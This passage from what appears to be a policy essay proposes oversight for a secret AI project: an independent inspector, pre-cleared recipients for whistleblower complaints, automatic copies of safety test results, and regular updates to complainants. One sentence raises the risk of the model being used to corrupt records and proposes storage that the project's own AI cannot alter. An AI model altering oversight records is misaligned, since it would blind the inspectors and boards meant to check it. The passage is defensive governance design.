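### Could founders design something better?

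An inspector chosen by several states would address the biggest weakness of both systems, which is that the accused can often influence whoever investigates them. The nearest precedent is the UN's investigations office, whose head cannot serve a second term and so has no reason to please anyone to get one. The founders of a joint AI project could require a two-thirds majority to appoint or remove the inspector, with no veto for the largest member. They might fail to agree and leave the post empty, or settle on someone unlikely to challenge them. Keeping the old inspector in office until a new one starts would at least make deadlock less attractive to a state with something to hide.

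A single government can't copy this exactly, but it could prevent the project from choosing its own inspector. The head of GAO, Congress's audit office, serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss them. An AI inspector with the same terms would be considerably safer than the ICIG. But Congress could remove this inspector, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The inspector could therefore investigate and report, but probably couldn't order the project to stop using a model.

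Founders could also name the recipients of complaints in advance and clear them for every secret in the project. A national project might name the senior members of both parties on each intelligence committee and a few of their staff. A joint project might name a legislator or judge from each member state. The engineer could approach any of them in a secure room, without directions from the DNI or permission from the country that produced the document. This would have prevented the delay to the 2025 complaint and given Brendan Whelan, the chemical weapons inspector, someone he could safely tell.

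Security officials would rightly object that every new recipient is another target for spies, but ten recipients are a modest addition to a project that might employ thousands of people. A more serious problem is that recipients may be unable to act on what they learn if they can't tell anyone else. The congressional leaders who read the 2025 complaint had to hand it back, and they never got the full intelligence report. Named recipients would therefore need the right to keep a copy, consult a scientist with the same clearance, and call a closed meeting of the whole board or committee. The project's head should not be able to cancel their access, because a head accused of wrongdoing could then silence them by withdrawing their clearances.

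Neither proposal is much use without access to the model. The inspector would need a copy of every safety test result, sent automatically as engineers produce it, and enough computing power to repeat the tests. The managers in the worked example could still have misled the board, but the inspector would have had the original results. Automatic copies would also protect the engineer, who could tell the inspector which file to look at without taking documents out of the building. A project head with secret control of the model might still use it to corrupt the records, so the copies should go to a system that the project's own AI can't alter.

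Unlike the UN's rules, the EU directive protects people who go public without waiting if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. A project full of state secrets is unlikely to allow disclosures to newspapers on those terms, because one mistaken engineer could reveal a dangerous technique to the world. It could accept a narrower rule that lets an engineer who fears imminent harm go to all the named recipients on the first day.

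SB 53 also requires large developers to send monthly updates to anyone who uses the internal channel, and to tell their board every quarter about the reports they have received and how they responded. In a secret project, the updates could go through the inspector to keep the engineer's name from the managers. An engineer who heard nothing for a month would then know that something had gone wrong. Under the UN's policy, silence becomes a reason to report elsewhere only after six months.
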